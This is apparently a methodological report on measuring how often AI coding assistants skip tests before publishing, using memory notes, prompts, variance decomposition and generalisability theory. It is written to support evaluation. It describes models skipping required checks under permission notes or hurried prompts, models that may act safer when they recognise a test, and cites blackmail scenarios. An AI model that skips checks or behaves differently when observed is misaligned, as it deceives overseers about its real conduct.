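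If the effects of model and memory simply added up, A would skip the tests 23.5 + 14.5 + 18.5 = 56.5% of the time with its note. It skips them 70% of the time, 13.5 points more. The other three combinations of model and memory also differ from the prediction by 13.5 points in one direction or the other, so this interaction contributes 13.5² = 182.25. The remaining interactions together contribute 9, bringing the total to 768.75.

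| Source | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 342.25 | 44.5% |
| Model | 210.25 | 27.3% |
| Model-by-memory interaction | 182.25 | 23.7% |
| Prompt | 25 | 3.3% |
| Other interactions | 9 | 1.2% |

The note adds 64 points to A's average but only 10 to B's, so it would be misleading to conclude from the first row that memory is the main cause. The 27.3% for the model is also easy to misread, because nearly all of the difference between A and B appears only when they have notes. The company should rely on the eight rates to decide which model to buy or which notes to delete.

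The shares depend on the conditions tested. The prompt accounts for only 3.3% of the variance in the full design, but for 82% among the four results without memory. If the company replaced the hurried prompt with a direct order to publish without testing, and both models obeyed 90% of the time with or without a note, the prompt's share would rise to 81%, while memory's would fall to 4% and the model's to 2.5%. Such an order is like Mischel's red light, and it hides differences that remain under the neutral prompt.

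A small interaction can change direction with the unit of measurement. Hurrying A raises its skip rate by 8 percentage points without a note and 20 with one, so the note seems to make A more sensitive to pressure. In odds (the chance of skipping divided by the chance of not skipping), hurrying multiplies A's figure by 5.4 without the note and 2.7 with it, so the note seems to make A less sensitive. The large interaction between model and memory remains when measured in odds. Under the neutral prompt, the note multiplies A's odds by about 73 and B's by about 5.

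### Reading a note and writing one

A and B each read their own note, so B, like Fable 5, may have done better as a reader or as a writer. To find out which, the company can give B the note that A wrote. Let Y(B, m_A) be the rate at which B skips the tests after reading A's note. The difference between the models is then

Y(B, m_B) − Y(A, m_A) = [Y(B, m_A) − Y(A, m_A)] + [Y(B, m_B) − Y(B, m_A)]

The first bracket changes the reader and keeps the note, and the second keeps the reader and changes the note. If B skips the tests 25% of the time with A's note under the neutral prompt, we get

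10 − 60 = (25 − 60) + (10 − 25) = −35 − 15

Changing the model that reads the notes from A to B accounts for 35 points of the improvement, and changing the model that writes them accounts for 15. This split assumes that the reader changes first, as it would when a company replaces A with B. The rate would fall from 60% to 25% on the day of the switch, while A's notes are still in place, and to 10% once B has replaced them with its own. By the formula that Choi and colleagues used for inherited histories, A's notes move B 30% of the way towards A's behaviour.

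The split depends on whether we change the note or the reader first. Suppose A skips the tests 30% of the time with B's note. If we change the note first, writing accounts for 60 − 30 = 30 points and reading for 30 − 10 = 20. Both orders are valid, but they give different results because a careful note reduces skipping more for A than for B, which is already cautious. The value of better writing therefore depends on who will read it. The company could average the two orders, which gives 27.5 points for reading and 22.5 for writing, but the four rates are more useful.

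Such dependence also appears in real measurements of recall. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) had Gemini and Qwen3-32B answer questions from the same stored memories. Qwen scored 15.6 points lower than Gemini with memories from one system and exactly the same with those from another. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) varied both the model that wrote the memory and the model that read it. Most readers were more accurate with memory that GPT-5.6 Luna had built, but readers using the same memory also had different strengths. These studies measured factual answers, so they don't show how large the reading and writing effects would be for skipped checks.

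### How many situations and repeats

Generalisability theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how much a score would change if the tester had chosen other situations, wordings or occasions. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, introduces it with a test of writing ability. The test-takers differ more in which essay topics suit them than in which raters favour them, so adding a topic improves the measurement more than adding a rater.

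For models in a set of situations, the generalisability coefficient is

G = V_m / (V_m + V_ms/n_s + V_e/(n_s·n_r))

V_m is the variance between models' general levels, V_ms is the variance of their particular reactions to situations, and V_e is the residual. There are n_s situations, with n_r repeats of each. A coefficient near 1 means that another sample of situations would probably rank the models in much the same order. If the three variances are 10, 30 and 60, then 20 situations with 5 repeats give 10 / (10 + 1.5 + 0.6), or .83. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, describe values above .80 as excellent.

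The same variances predict how well a model's profile of reactions would correlate with a second profile from new runs in the same situations. Only the residual differs between the two, so the expected correlation is V_ms / (V_ms + V_e/n_r). A tester with 100 runs per model has to choose between these aims:

| Situations | Repeats in each | G for the model's average | Expected profile correlation |
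|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | .60 | .91 |
| 20 | 5 | .83 | .71 |
| 100 | 1 | .92 | .33 |

Testing a hundred situations once each would be best for ranking models. To find if-then signatures, the company needs to repeat each situation, but five situations would be too few because profiles that short often correlate by chance. Twenty situations with five repeats each is a reasonable compromise.

The .83 describes how well the test ranks models. A company that has set a limit, such as skipping no more than 5% of checks, also has to consider whether the situations it chose happened to be easy or difficult. For such decisions, Brennan uses a stricter coefficient that counts differences in difficulty between situations as error. If the variance between situations is 40, this adds 40/20 to the denominator, and the coefficient falls to .71.

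The formula also leaves out variation from the notes and the wording. If all the runs use a single permission note, and models' reactions to particular notes have a variance of 20, the coefficient falls from .83 to .31. Adding situations would barely raise it, but using ten notes would raise it to .71.

Coefficients from real studies can be low. Hung obtained .35 for models' preferences with five methods of asking, and estimated that a study would need about 38 methods to reach .80. For the safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the coefficient is .25 with 4 benchmarks and 4 scaffolds, and would rise only to about .51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds. These projections depend on how accurately the variances were estimated. Two models are far too few to estimate V_m, so a company comparing only A and B should report the difference between them, with its margin of error, instead of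 a coefficient.

### Testing a signature on new situations

Once the company has the first half of the results, it can write down a prediction. For instance, it might predict that A will skip the tests after reading a permission for some other task, but not after reading a note that tests are slow, and that B won't skip them in either case. The company then runs the situations it put aside.

A high correlation between profiles in the old situations shows that the pattern recurs. If the pattern also appears in the new situations, that suggests the tester has identified the feature that matters. If A's pattern recurs only in the old situations, the cause may be an unnoticed detail they share, such as a file name.

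The company should also check that A's earlier profile predicts A's later behaviour better than B's profile does. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports a similar check on a language model's predictions of how particular people would answer a survey. The predictions explained 4.4% of the variance in how people's answers differed from the average, but less than 0.04% after the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else. The original predictions were weak, but they contained some information specific to the individual.

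### From results to conclusions

| Result | What the company can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A skips more than B without memory, in every wording and in new situations | the models have different dispositions | which part of training produced the difference |
| A and B are alike without memory but differ after reading the same note | they differ in how they respond to such notes, which is also a disposition | whether other kinds of note have the same effect |
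| A and B differ with their own notes but not with the same note | they write different notes | whether one model words notes too broadly or the other leaves out useful permissions |
| an irrelevant note raises the rate as much as the permission note | the effect does not depend on the permission | whether length, heading or tone is responsible |
| a hurried prompt raises the rate in both models with every memory | the prompt has an effect of its own | whether most models share this reaction |
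| both models almost never skip the tests | the models are careful under these conditions | whether the situations were too easy, or the models recognised a test |
| a pattern recurs in the old situations but not in new ones | the models react to something in the old situations | which detail it is |

"Alike" in the second row requires evidence that any difference is small. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a real one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and treated two conditions as equivalent only when the whole interval of plausible differences fell within it. The payment company could choose a wider margin if a difference of 2 points would not change its decision.

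### Cost and access

Two models, five memory conditions, two prompts, 20 situations and five repeats make 2,000 runs, which would cost $1,000 at 50 cents each, besides the work of writing the situations. The company could begin with the no-memory condition and each model's own notes, which takes 800 runs, and swap notes between the models only if a difference appears. It should then rerun the conditions that showed the largest differences, because these tend to be partly luck in a first round. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing which brands models recommend, uses generalisability theory to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

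Hidden instructions are harder to deal with, because a commercial assistant may add a system prompt that customers can't read, and its software may rewrite the request. For example, the scaffold that had opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 removed the answer options from most of the text its copies of the model received. No one could have learned this from the score alone. A company that buys access through a developer interface can supply its own system prompt and log each request it sends. Its findings then apply to the model with those instructions, and the finished product may behave differently. A company that can test only the product can still compare memories and prompts, but it should attribute differences between products to the whole product, including its hidden instructions.

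A supplier may also update a model without notice. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by requesting models under fixed version names. If a product doesn't offer fixed versions, the company can repeat the same few situations every day. If the results change suddenly, runs from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Another objection is that a scripted session followed by a tidy note hardly resembles months of real work. The company could copy its assistant's actual history, with the employees' permission, and remove or replace one memory. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did something similar with agents in the middle of a task. It split each run into copies that kept the agent's memory, erased it or replaced it with memory of similar length from another task. Success fell by 14.1 percentage points with no memory and by 11.5 with the wrong one, so the agents depended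 on what the memory contained. But a removed note may leave traces elsewhere in the history, such as in a project file the assistant edited while following it, and the comparison would then underestimate the note's total effect. Scripted sessions avoid this problem, so it makes sense to use both.

### Models that recognise a test

If A recognises the test and B does not, A may look safer even though it would skip more checks in ordinary work. The same doubt applied to the comparison of Mythos 5 with newer models. The memory conditions can add to the problem, because a model might take an out-of-place note, such as one about houseplants in a payment project, as a sign of an experiment.

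Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is a sensible start, but it can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The company also cannot simply drop the runs that contain such remarks, because the remaining runs might come mostly from unusual situations or from ones in which the model reasoned very little.

Varying the clues on purpose is better. The company can run the same task in an obviously artificial project with three files and in a copy of its real project, including old files and half-finished work. If A skips 2% of checks in the first and 20% in the second, the 2% figure is a poor guide to real use. Because the real project is also larger, a third version that is large but obviously artificial would help separate the effect of A recognizing a test from the effect of difficulty.

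Later models may also have read about published scenarios during training. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose first phase of training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have learned the scenarios in that phase. The models might still have noticed that a story looked contrived. A company that tests current models has to write new situations and keep them private. It also has to clear the assistant's memory between runs, or the assistant may learn about the test from a note it saved in an earlier run.

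No set of clues can rule out a model that notices every artificial situation, so the company should also compare its predictions with the logs of ordinary work. Suppose it has chosen B, the assistant has a permission note, and 30% of requests are hurried. From the test results, the company would predict that B will skip 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 18% = 12.4% of the checks. If the logs show 35%, the test has missed something. B may have recognized that it was being tested, the real notes may be broader than those in the test, or employees may be asking in ways that the test prompts did not cover.
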